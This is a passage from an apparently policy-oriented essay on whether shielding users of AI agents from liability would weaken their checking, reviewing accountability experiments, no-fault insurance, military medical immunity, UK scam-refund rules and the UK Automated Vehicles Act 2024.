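An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would lend several hundred drivers the same model of Level 2 car. A randomly chosen half would pay $2 every time the cabin camera recorded them looking away for more than two seconds. Separately, a randomly chosen half of all the drivers would have to pay the first $2,000 of any crash damage they caused, while insurance covered the others in full. Everyone would get the same reminders and instructions. Crashes would be too rare to compare, so the researchers would measure long glances away from the road during everyday driving and responses to staged faults on a test track.

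If the $2 charge reduced long glances and the $2,000 liability did not, the problem with liability would be that it is too remote. If neither made any difference, the attention view would look stronger. If drivers who faced the $2,000 liability watched the road more closely than fully insured drivers, ordinary liability would be making them more attentive, and a shield could weaken that effect. Insurers already sell both kinds of cover, but customers choose between them, so data from existing policies couldn't replace random assignment.

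## Whether being held accountable makes people check more

Every pilot and driver in those studies was accountable for lapses, so the studies can't show how much accountability contributed to their vigilance. Since the 1990s, psychologists have varied accountability directly, usually by telling some participants that they will have to explain themselves afterwards and comparing them with participants who don't expect to.

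### What people had to answer for

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in a simulated cockpit. Participants who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to the bias. This result is based on participants' own sense of accountability, which may differ from what the experimenters told them.

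Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick followed it in 2000 with a more precise experiment. Students did a flight task like the one Skitka used to compare people with and without an automated aid. Different groups had to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded, or how well they kept a symbol on its target. A control group did not have to justify anything. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking did not. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, adds that accountability improved performance on the task as a whole.

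The students seem to have put their effort where they expected questions. If Ruth's business partner only ever asks why parts arrived late, Ruth will probably approve drafts faster but not more carefully. A liability shield might likewise shift her attention to what she still has to answer for, such as the shop's spending.

Accountability may matter more when the automation is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated that difference. This suggests that shielding users from liability would do the most harm where agents are least reliable. However, even the better aid was wrong far more often than any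 agent Ruth would keep for ten weeks, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare mistakes.

### Pilots who were made accountable and pilots who felt it

Professional pilots, unlike students, can lose a licence. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues reported a simulator study of 25 professional pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. The flights included opportunities for omission and commission errors, and the experimenters varied whether pilots were accountable for their performance. Accountability made no significant difference to how well they did.

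The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they had felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

This second finding is only a correlation, because an experimenter can randomly choose who will face questions but not who will feel accountable. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had just checked everything carefully may also have been more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots also tended to recall expected cues that had never appeared, so their memories were not very reliable.

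The result for imposed accountability doesn't have this problem. It is also more relevant to a shield, because a legislature can change what people must answer for but can't directly change what they feel. But with so few pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Professional pilots have also spent years answering to examiners, employers and regulators, so an experimenter's questions may have added little. The study doesn't show how they would have flown without ever having had to answer to anyone.

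### Telling people that the law makes them responsible

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) used instructions that were more like a statute. The 93 participants, nearly all students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group got only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

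The legal message had some effect on people's sense of responsibility, which the third group rated at 3.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 in the basic group. But the third group did not check significantly more. In the first task they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the basic group and 15.2 in the group that had read about errors.

In terms of the checking rule, the warning raised p, the probability users assigned to an error, while the legal message raised something like b, the share of the harm they felt was theirs. Only the warning clearly increased checking, and it did not significantly improve users' choices. All three groups picked more than four of the five best applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

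The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of responsibility. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the legal and basic groups ran from 3.9 fewer pages to 8.2 more, so the legal message could have worked as well as the warning appeared to. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them anyway. If so, the basic group also felt some accountability, and the comparison understates its effect.

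Their other explanation draws on earlier research, which found that people do better when they are held responsible for how they make a decision than for how it turns out. This explanation doesn't fit the experiment well, because the third group expected questions about their reasoning. But the earlier finding could matter for the choice of legal rule, because strict liability makes users answer for outcomes, whereas negligence makes them answer mainly for how careful they were. If the finding carries over to AI agents, a shield that removed strict liability but kept liability for negligence would preserve the more useful kind of accountability.

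### Putting money at risk

These participants risked nothing worse than embarrassment. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) made some crowdworkers lose money for wrong answers. The 85 people in their analysis judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing the verdict of an AI system that was wrong about half the time. Forty expected a fixed payment, and the other 45 could lose part of a bonus. In half of the task, each wrong answer cost them $0.80 of a possible $2, and in the other half, $0.10 of a possible $1.

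People with $0.80 at stake spent longer considering the AI system's advice than people on fixed pay, and they were more likely to switch to its answer when it was right. They were no more likely to resist it when it was wrong. People with $0.10 at stake resisted wrong advice less often than those on fixed pay. All these effects were tiny, and overall accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with money at risk.

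The result seems to count against the moral hazard view, because resisting wrong advice is the part of this task most like catching an agent's error. But guessing would get about half the answers right, and these workers apparently couldn't tell a fake review from a genuine one, so checking harder would have helped them little. In Ruth's case, a call to the manufacturer would probably have exposed the mistake.

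The $0.10 result may mean that a token penalty is worse than none, perhaps because people infer from it that a mistake hardly matters. But the same workers also faced the larger penalty, so $0.10 may have seemed trivial only by comparison with $0.80.

Other experiments with payments had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people fact-checked an AI model's output, and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus did not improve their accuracy overall, but it seemed to help on items the model had got wrong, where an effect would matter most. The evidence for this was marginal (p = 0.049), and the researchers ran some of the bonus versions a week later than others. The paper also cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which larger payments reduced overreliance on AI.

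The form of the incentive seems to matter too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI advice and improved decisions, while static ones encouraged people to chase the reward at the expense of doing the task well. Similarly, Tesla drivers nudged the wheel with a knee to satisfy the car's check that their hands were on it.

### How an approval screen affects responsibility

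Things other than a liability shield can also make users feel less answerable. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into difficulty, they had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. An AI system greyed out the options it classed as unsafe, leaving some people with six options and others with four, two or only one. In the last video every option led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

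Participants with a single option felt less morally responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no detectable difference among those three groups. All participants could also reject the options, so those with only one had much the same choice as Ruth has on her approval screen. Her choice is more meaningful because she can prevent the harm by refusing to send an email, whereas a drone in trouble will usually still cause harm if someone refuses to steer it. Still, a screen that presents one finished draft may weaken her sense of responsibility even if she is fully liable.

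The people who felt least responsible also made the best decisions, because the AI system had removed nearly all the wrong ones. So a survey showing that shielded users feel less responsible would not prove that they let more errors through. Researchers would have to measure the share of errors that users catch.

Cummings argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from the harm they do. She cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give another person electric shocks when they could see the person, but only 35% refused when they couldn't. Milgram was studying obedience to an authority rather than carelessness, but Ruth never sees the wholesaler's cancelled orders either, and a claim for $9,000 might be the first she hears of them. If the wholesaler knows it can't recover anything, it may not bother to tell her, and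 she will go on believing that her agent makes no mistakes.

### Which parts of liability a shield removes

A court that finds someone negligent orders them to pay, says how they should have behaved and blames them for falling short. Eisenberg and Engel (2016), in *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, designed an experiment to separate four motives that might keep people from causing harm: reluctance to harm a bystander, respect for a norm, fear of blame and fear of having to pay.

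Each active participant chose how much of a profitable but risky activity to undertake, while a passive participant bore the possible loss. At first, the active participants knew only the profits and losses, and which choice would earn them the most. The researchers then announced the level of activity that would be best for the active and passive participants combined. Next, they introduced a 50% chance that anyone who exceeded this level and caused harm would be audited and blamed for it. Finally, people who were blamed also had to compensate the victim. Mark Geistfeld's review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, gives the share of people who still chose the most profitable level of risk at each stage. The last column of the table adds the nearest equivalent for Ruth.

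| What the active participant faced | Share choosing the most profitable risk | Nearest equivalent for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Profits and losses only | 86% | A total shield, with no statement of how users should behave |
| The same, plus an announced norm | 65% | A total shield, with a duty of care that nobody enforces |
| The same, plus possible blame | 58% | A court can find her careless but can't award damages |
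| The same, plus possible compensation | 33% | No shield |

Money accounts for 25 points of the 53-point fall, and the norm and the threat of blame account for the other 28. On these figures, a shield that removed only the obligation to pay would preserve about half of the effect of negligence liability. Ruth's statute would also remove the official standard and official blame if the wholesaler's claim fails as soon as she cites it, because no court would then consider whether she should have opened the draft. A cap on damages would leave the standard and the blame in place.

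The percentages won't transfer to shop owners. The experiment added each force on top of the earlier ones, so it doesn't show what money would have done without a norm or blame. Eisenberg and Engel also found no effect of reluctance to harm a bystander, which Geistfeld attributes to the design. The profit and loss functions were complicated, and the instructions pointed out the most profitable choice, so participants may have seen an investment problem, whereas they would have seen a real injury as a moral problem. Announcing a norm may then have reminded them that someone else could lose. Ruth probably needs less reminding that it is wrong to accuse a supplier falsely.

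Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, tested whether liability can work even when it is too weak to deter a selfish person. In groups of four, participants chose between a harmless action that earned them 6 tokens and a harmful one that earned them 14 to 22 but cost each of the other three people 4. Choosing the harmful action therefore earned them 8 to 16 more tokens and cost the others 12 in total. Some versions had no liability. In others, people who did harm had to compensate the victims, either always or only half the time. Under a negligence rule, they paid only if the damage exceeded the gain.

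When strict liability applied half the time, the expected payment was 6 tokens. The harmful action always earned at least 8, so a purely selfish person would have ignored the law. Yet the groups came much closer to the best overall result than they did without a law. Deffains and colleagues estimate that liability also made people give more weight to other people's uncompensated losses, and that strict liability may have done this more than negligence. But under weak enforcement, strict liability also discouraged some harmful actions whose benefits exceeded the damage.

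The checking rule leaves out the possibility that liability also makes people care more about outsiders. If it does, removing liability could reduce care even among users who had little to fear from a lawsuit. But Deffains and colleagues cite an experiment by Angelova and colleagues in which about half the participants paid to take care even without liability, so a shield would not make everyone careless.

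Participants in both experiments deliberately chose how much risk to impose on someone else. That choice is more like Ruth's decision about whether to let her agent write to strangers than her attention to the three-hundredth draft. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a liability shield would change what people delegate than that it would change how well they monitor the AI.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a possible lawsuit

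Experiments on accountability tend to be short, and the participants know that someone will question them soon, whether or not anything goes wrong. Ruth, like the Level 2 drivers, is unlikely to face a lawsuit, and she could leave hundreds of drafts unchecked without facing one. By contrast, even the weak liability in *Laws and Norms* made people pay half the time.

The researcher's presence may also have made accountability look more effective than it is. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier experiments on people working with automation, the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner, without an authority figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources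 they shared and in their own and the partner's scores, but not significantly in their combined score or in how ready they felt to justify their actions. So expecting an interview can change behaviour even when no researcher is watching, though the simulation didn't test whether people catch a machine's errors.

Wilkins adds that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. This is a serious gap when judging a liability shield, because Ruth lapsed after ten good weeks. The students who made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy might also have become complacent if the task had gone on for months.

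A lawsuit could have a stronger effect in one respect, since $9,000 matters more to most people than an awkward interview. But these experiments added accountability, while a shield removes accountability that people may have had all their working lives. Someone who has always read before signing may keep doing so out of habit. The loss of vigilance after a shield could therefore be smaller, or slower to appear, than the gain in these experiments.

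Taken together, the experiments are better evidence that regular reviews make people check more than that liability does. Ruth's Friday meeting with her business partner shares most features of the laboratory interviews. It is certain to happen, comes soon, and covers drafts that did no harm as well as those that did. Her statute does not affect that meeting, but in a larger firm, managers may review approvals mainly because the firm would have to pay for a bad one. If a shield also covers the firm, the firm may stop holding the reviews, and its employees would lose the accountability most likely to keep them checking.

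### When it is safer to agree with the machine

People who expect to have to justify a decision have a reason to choose whatever is easiest to justify. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability usually helps most when people know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know the audience's views can agree with them, and people who have already decided may put their effort into defending the decision.

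Following an AI system can be the easier choice to defend. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI system had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI system's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of the duty of care in the first version and 53% in the second, although the patient suffered the same brain damage in both.

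In earlier work with the same hypothetical case, the team found that jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Radiologists who fear liability will order follow-up scans they consider unnecessary, which will cost patients money and make them anxious.

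The experiments measured what jurors thought of a written case, not what radiologists do. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, which offers a little evidence about the people making the decisions. In that survey, the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made the managers' use of AI advice less appropriate, but the results show only how managers said they would behave.

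If liability does have this effect, a badly drafted shield could make it worse. Suppose Ruth's agent tells her to refuse a delivery of brake pads as counterfeit, but the certificate in the box convinces her they are genuine. If she sends them back, the wholesaler loses a small sale and probably won't sue. If she accepts them and a cyclist's brakes fail, the cyclist's lawyer will find the agent's warning in her log. Even without a shield, then, she has a reason to follow the agent's advice against her own judgement.

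The statute protects her from liability for harm the agent causes. But a court might decide that fitting the pads against the agent's advice was her own act, and so not covered. She would then face no liability for following the agent, but could have to pay if she overruled it and was wrong. To avoid encouraging that kind of commission error, the statute would have to protect reasonable decisions to overrule an agent as well as decisions to follow it.

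## What happened when the law removed liability in other fields

In the accountability experiments, people answered to a researcher, usually within the hour. A change in the law alters what people actually owe, often for millions of people and for years. Legal changes are therefore closer to Ruth's statute than the experiments are, but it is harder to tell what would have happened without them.

Suppose a state protects drivers from lawsuits, and road deaths there rise by 8%. The cause may have been an icy winter or cheap petrol rather than the law. But if deaths rose by only 5% in similar states that kept the old law, the extra three percentage points are an estimate of the law's effect. Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* comparison. It works only if deaths would have risen equally in both places without the change, which is doubtful if the state changed its law because its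 roads were already becoming more dangerous.

Even a sound estimate from another field may not apply to Ruth. Shielding people from liability will look harmless if they could never have prevented the harm, because they had no precautions to give up. People who still bear part of the loss, or who lose their protection if they are careless, keep a reason to take care. Motor insurance, medicine and payment fraud differ on all three points.

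### No-fault motor insurance

Under ordinary American law, careless drivers are liable for the injuries they cause, and their insurers usually pay. Under *no-fault* insurance, injured people claim from their own insurers, whoever caused the crash. In most versions, they can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold. Massachusetts adopted the system in 1971, and 16 states had it by 1975.

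Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated from insurance claims that modest thresholds halved the number of people who sued successfully, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. But a death normally passes any threshold, so drivers stayed liable for the worst harm they could do. If no-fault led to more deaths, it probably did so by making people drive more or take less care in general, because drivers can't limit their carelessness to accidents that cause minor injuries.

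*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) compared each state with itself over time, using data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998. It allowed for nationwide changes from year to year and for factors such as unemployment, income and the share of young adults. Most states had made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, and compulsory insurance might affect driving by itself. To separate the two effects, Cohen and Dehejia kept only the years in which a state had at least one of these laws. In that sample, deaths per person were about 6% higher under no-fault than under compulsory insurance alone, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the country. Deaths also rose more where the state made it harder to sue.

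The estimate depends on the few states that changed either their no-fault law or their insurance requirement without changing the other. Massachusetts and New York already required insurance when they adopted no-fault, and Georgia and Nevada still required it after they dropped no-fault. Anything else that affected driving in those states at the time could distort the result. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at a four-year window around each new law, the estimated effect was less than a third as large and no longer statistically significant. That sample was less than half the size of the full one, so the true effect could still be nearly as big as the main estimate.

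In 2001 David Loughran of RAND reached the opposite conclusion. He studied accidents between 1967 and 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states that adopted it between 1971 and 1976. He also found no correlation between no-fault and a state's overall accident rate or its rate of driver negligence. Negligence is arguably a better measure of care than deaths, which also depend on seat belts and how fast ambulances arrive.

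Compulsory insurance may explain part of the disagreement. If Loughran's comparison captured the effects of compulsory insurance and no-fault together, a fall in deaths from compulsory insurance could have hidden a rise from no-fault. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that compulsory insurance might reduce deaths because drivers who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and had a new reason to avoid crashes. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Cohen and Dehejia used the full set of states and years, their estimate for no-fault shrank but remained significant.

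The studies also cover different periods. Drivers may take years to change their habits, so a study that runs to 1998 should show a larger effect than a study that stops in 1989. Or the states may have become less alike for unrelated reasons, and over a longer period those differences could more easily be mistaken for an effect of the law. The weak result for the four-year window fits either explanation.

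Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, tried to account for why some states chose no-fault and others didn't, and also found that it was associated with more fatal accidents. Some rise in deaths therefore seems more likely than none, but the 6% figure is not settled.

Another estimate from Cohen and Dehejia is a reason for caution about the size of the effects they found. Liability insurance also protects drivers from having to pay, and they estimated that road deaths rose by 2% for every percentage point of drivers who became insured because the law required it. An average 1% of drivers account for 1% of deaths, so if the newly insured drivers started out average, their death rate would have had to triple to add another 2%. Cohen and Dehejia point out that uninsured drivers may well be riskier than average, but an effect that large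 is still hard to believe.

### Soldiers who could not sue their doctors

Researchers can rarely compare patients who can sue with similar patients who can't, as NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) explains. The US military is an exception. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used the fact that active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals. Their families could sue over care in the same hospitals, and both groups could sue over care in civilian ones.

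Soldiers and their families differ in age and health, so simply comparing them would prove little. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of hospitals on military bases. Suppose a base hospital closes, and a soldier and another soldier's wife both have to use a civilian hospital. The wife could already sue, but the soldier gains that right. If treatment then intensifies more for soldiers than for families, the right to sue is a likely reason. The closures are useful because they forced patients to move. If soldiers had chosen to switch, those who went to civilian hospitals might have been the sicker ones.

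Frakes and Gruber found that immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call the evidence suggestive. But a military hospital may treat soldiers differently for its own reasons, such as getting them back on duty quickly, and that difference would show up in the comparison as an effect of immunity.

The immunity also removed little financial risk for the doctors themselves, because when a soldier's family sues over care in a military hospital, the defendant is the US government and not the doctor. If immunity still changed how doctors treated patients, they may have been responding to the prospect of an investigation or a mark on their record, which would fit Eisenberg and Engel's finding that blame matters as well as money. Immunity might have had a larger effect on doctors who would otherwise have had to pay damages themselves.

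It is harder to say whether the lost care was useful. In an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said that much of the reduction seemed to come from fewer diagnostic tests. Frakes and Gruber mostly counted common tests, such as scans and electrocardiograms. Doctors don't pay for the scans they order, but they may face a claim if they omit one, so liability gives them a reason to order too many. Doctors had probably been ordering some of the missing tests to protect themselves.

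But a study can find no measurable harm even when someone was harmed. If a test finds a treatable illness in one patient in 5,000, doctors could stop ordering it with hardly any effect on average outcomes, but the loss to that one patient would be serious. Reviewing an AI agent's drafts is similar, because most reviews find nothing and their value comes from the rare one that does. A study that measured only average outcomes for Ruth's suppliers might have missed the wholesaler's $9,000.

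### Refunds for people tricked into paying

In an *authorised push payment* scam, a criminal persuades someone to send money, for example by posing as their builder and emailing new bank details. Because the customer made the payment willingly, British banks had no general duty to refund it, although many had signed a voluntary code. Since October 2024 they have had to reimburse most victims within five business days, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

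Customers can still lose money. The bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and need not refund more than £85,000. It can also refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, such as by ignoring its warnings. Banks can't apply the £100 deduction or the negligence exception to vulnerable customers whose circumstances made it harder to protect themselves. Payment Expert (2025) describes the deduction and the exception as safeguards against the moral hazard that critics of the rule feared.

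The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned an evaluation of the rule's first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It finds no evidence that customers had become less cautious. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam.

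These figures are weak evidence about caution. A customer can become much more careless without being grossly negligent, and banks told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought someone had been careless. One bank used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it, so the rejection rate probably depends more on the bank than on how careful its customers are.

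The fall in losses doesn't show whether customers became less careful either, because banks tightened their own controls over the same period. If those controls had stopped 28% of losses while customers became 10% easier to fool, total losses would still have fallen by about 21%. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake sales. That might be because shoppers had become less careful, but there is also some evidence that fraudsters were splitting thefts into several smaller payments.

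Two further facts suggest that the rule hardly tested moral hazard. First, most customers already had some protection. Banks refunded 54% of scam losses before the rule and 65% after it, so the average share left with the customer (b in the checking rule) fell only from 0.46 to 0.35. Second, few people knew about the change, and people can't become less careful because of protection they don't know they have. Frontier Economics cite a PSR survey from January 2025 in which only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed.

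A better test would start with customers of the banks that had never signed the voluntary code. Those banks refunded only 17% of losses in 2023, while the signatories refunded 68%, so their customers gained the most protection. Researchers could measure caution directly if they had data on how often these customers went ahead with a payment after the same scam warning, before and after October 2024.

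The evidence about the banks is stronger. Receiving banks had paid almost nothing before they became liable. Afterwards, the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved somewhat anyway, but one told the evaluators that the new liability was "the main driver behind the investment" in its controls. These included software to detect scams and the power to hold risky payments. Liability seems to have made firms more careful when it moved to them, as De Chiara and colleagues' model predicts for AI developers, but Ruth's statute doesn't move liability to anyone in particular.

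### Which case is most like a user with an AI agent

The table compares each protected person with Ruth.

| | Driver under no-fault | Doctor treating a soldier | Tricked bank customer | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The other driver, and often the driver too | The patient | The customer, until the bank refunds it | The wholesaler |
| Could the protected person have prevented it? | Often | Sometimes, with another test | Sometimes, but a criminal was working to deceive them | Probably, by opening the draft and checking the claim |
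| Did they still bear some loss? | Yes: injury, fines, and liability for serious injuries | No damages, but possible harm to their career | Yes: up to £100, anything over £85,000, and uncovered payments | None of the $9,000, but possible harm to her reputation |
| Did the shield have conditions? | A limit on how serious the injury was, but no duty of care | It depended on the patient and the hospital, not on care | Yes: no gross negligence | None |
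| What happened | About 6% more deaths in one study, no effect in another | 5% less spending, no measurable harm | No sign of less caution, but few knew of the rule | |

The military doctor is the closest match. Somebody else suffers the harm, the protected person is in no physical danger, and the law protects careless people as much as careful ones. A doctor chooses whether to order a test that will probably find nothing, just as Ruth chooses whether to open a draft that is probably fine. Judging by the doctors, users with a shield would check somewhat less, but they would still do most of their checking.

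Ruth's checking could easily fall by more than the doctors' did. Doctors don't pay for the scans they order, but every check takes up Ruth's own time. Doctors also see their patients in person and work alongside colleagues and a superior officer, while Ruth may never meet anyone at the wholesaler. The lost checks would probably matter more too, because liable doctors may order too many tests, while users of AI agents who tap "approve" between other jobs are unlikely to be checking too much.

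Driving is also more like Ruth's job because it takes continuous attention as well as single decisions. But drivers risk injury themselves, so the moral hazard view predicts that they will respond less to a shield than she will. If Cohen and Dehejia are right that drivers responded anyway, that is a bad sign for a total shield. If Loughran is right, fear of injury may have kept drivers careful, and Ruth has no such fear. The rise in deaths per person could also have come partly from people driving more, just as a shield might lead Ruth to delegate more without changing how closely she watches.

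The bank customers are a poor guide to Ruth's statute, because the money they failed to protect was their own. They would be a better guide to a shield that refunded users whose agents wasted their money, as when the agent in Wagman's example booked a family's flights for the wrong weekend. A legislator considering such a shield could be somewhat reassured by the first year of the British rule, but should expect more people to learn of their protection over time.

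None of these people was supervising a machine, so any lesson for AI agents is by analogy. The drivers and doctors were doing the work themselves and had not come to trust someone else with it after ten good weeks. A user who has already stopped checking an agent because of its good record has less checking left to give up when a shield removes her liability. The effect on Ruth could therefore be smaller than the effect on a doctor, even though the shield gives her less reason to be careful.

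## What people do when they may look away: Level 3 driving

Unlike the drivers and doctors in those reforms, a person in a Level 3 car has handed the driving to a machine and may look away. Britain has passed a law that would also protect that person from prosecution for how the machine drives. It will be hard to tell from this law whether a liability shield makes people inattentive, because the better car, the permission to look away and the immunity all arrive together.

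### How the British immunity works

Suppose Megan commutes along the M4 in a car that the government has authorised to drive itself on motorways. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, in the part headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, she is the *user-in-charge* while the authorised feature is engaged and she is in the car, able to take control but not controlling it. If she climbs into the back to lie down, she stops being the user-in-charge, but section 49 still treats her as the driver.

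Under the immunity in section 47, while Megan is the user-in-charge, she commits no offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding, running a red light or careless driving. If the car makes a mistake just before she takes the wheel, such as swerving, she also isn't guilty of what follows unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

When the car approaches something it can't handle, such as roadworks, it may issue a transition demand. Under section 7, the government must set requirements for these demands. Megan must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must drive safely and legally in the meantime, and alert her again when the time is up. She keeps her immunity until that period ends, then loses it under section 48, whether or not she has touched the wheel. If she is still watching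 a film and an offence then occurs, she could be prosecuted as the driver. But the car must also deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and she stays immune if the offence results from its failure to do so.

She is still liable for unpaid tolls, for bad parking if she walks away from the car, and for offences that happen because she deliberately interfered with the equipment to make the feature work where it shouldn't. She is also liable for offences that concern her own condition or qualifications, such as being drunk. Section 54 creates an offence of using an automated car in a dangerous state, if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was engaged. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if someone dies. The Act therefore removes liability for failing to watch the car but keeps it for a bad decision to let the car drive, whereas Ruth's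 statute removes both.

In court, Megan would have to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't run out. The car's records should help her, because her immunity depends mostly on events that a car can record. UN Regulation 157, the international standard for the first Level 3 systems, requires a car to record the time of every activation, deactivation and transition demand. Ruth's log, by contrast, can't show whether she read a draft.

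Crash victims don't bear the cost of her immunity either. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by Britain's official law reform bodies, explains that under a 2018 Act insurers compensate people hurt by a listed car that was driving itself, without anyone having to prove fault. Ruth's wholesaler has no such insurer. If a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule, the report proposes that a regulator take the matter up with the company responsible for the self-driving system.

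The immunity probably hasn't protected anyone yet, so it probably hasn't made anyone less attentive either. The official text of the Act, current to 12 June 2026, records no start date for sections 46 to 52. Sections 55 and 56 have been in force since 1 January 2026, but they only extend older offences, such as tampering with a car, to cover software. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of Part 5, which sets up permits for automated taxis and buses, came into force on 15 May 2026. Much of the rest still needed detailed regulations in late July. The government was also consulting until 9 September on the safety principles it will use to assess cars, and the Act forbids it to authorise any car before those principles take effect.

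### Why the design of the car comes first

The Law Commissions started from the "problem of passivity", the familiar finding that people monitor machines badly. People whose eyes and minds have left the road can do little about an imminent collision. The Commissions concluded that the law shouldn't rely on such monitoring, and that a car should count as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally when nobody is monitoring the road, the car or the way it drives.

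Immunity follows from this argument. If the car doesn't need Megan's attention and the law allows her to divert it, a court can't fairly blame her for missing something. The law then reflects the common-cause view, because it excuses people on the grounds that they are no longer required to watch.

The Commissions did think it reasonable to expect a user to answer a transition demand. They distinguished *monitoring* from *receptivity* with an example from SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation. A person can hear a telephone ring without monitoring it. Similarly, Megan can read a report and still notice a chime, a flashing light and a vibrating seat.

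Other proposals would have asked more of the user. SAE's definition of Level 3 expects the user to respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre, even without a demand. French law and an Australian proposal expect users to respond to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected all these exceptions. Burst tyres were involved in 612 deaths in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers often brake hard, which makes matters worse. The Commissions also feared that such exceptions would reflect what the car couldn't do, rather than what a distracted person could, and that the person would then be blamed for the car's failures. Their threshold is therefore stricter than Level 3 but less strict than Level 4, since a car may still depend on the user to answer a demand.

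They also considered manufacturers' incentives. They wanted companies whose cars are safe without monitoring to have a clear commercial advantage, and permission to do something else on the motorway is a strong selling point. The same concern arises for AI developers in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

The Commissions go too far when they say that people "either pay attention or they do not". In Casner and Schooler's simulator, pilots' attention came and went, and they often timed their lapses sensibly. A criminal court still needs a clear rule, and one based on a recorded demand is easier to apply than one based on how attentive somebody was.

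More importantly for a liability shield, the argument shows that blaming Megan would be unfair, not that it would have no effect. She might glance up more often if she could lose her licence because the car ran a red light, even if that rule were unreasonable. Immunity could still make her look up less often. The Commissions answer that a car that depends on her looking up shouldn't have been authorised.

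### Germany's duty to stay ready, and Mercedes's promise

Germany, unlike Britain, already has Level 3 cars on its roads. A 2017 amendment lets drivers divert their attention while such a system is on, but they must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over when the car signals them to, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Important road signs and bad weather came up in the parliamentary debate as possible examples. The Law Commissions objected that someone who isn't concentrating is unlikely to notice a sign, or that the car isn't responding to it.

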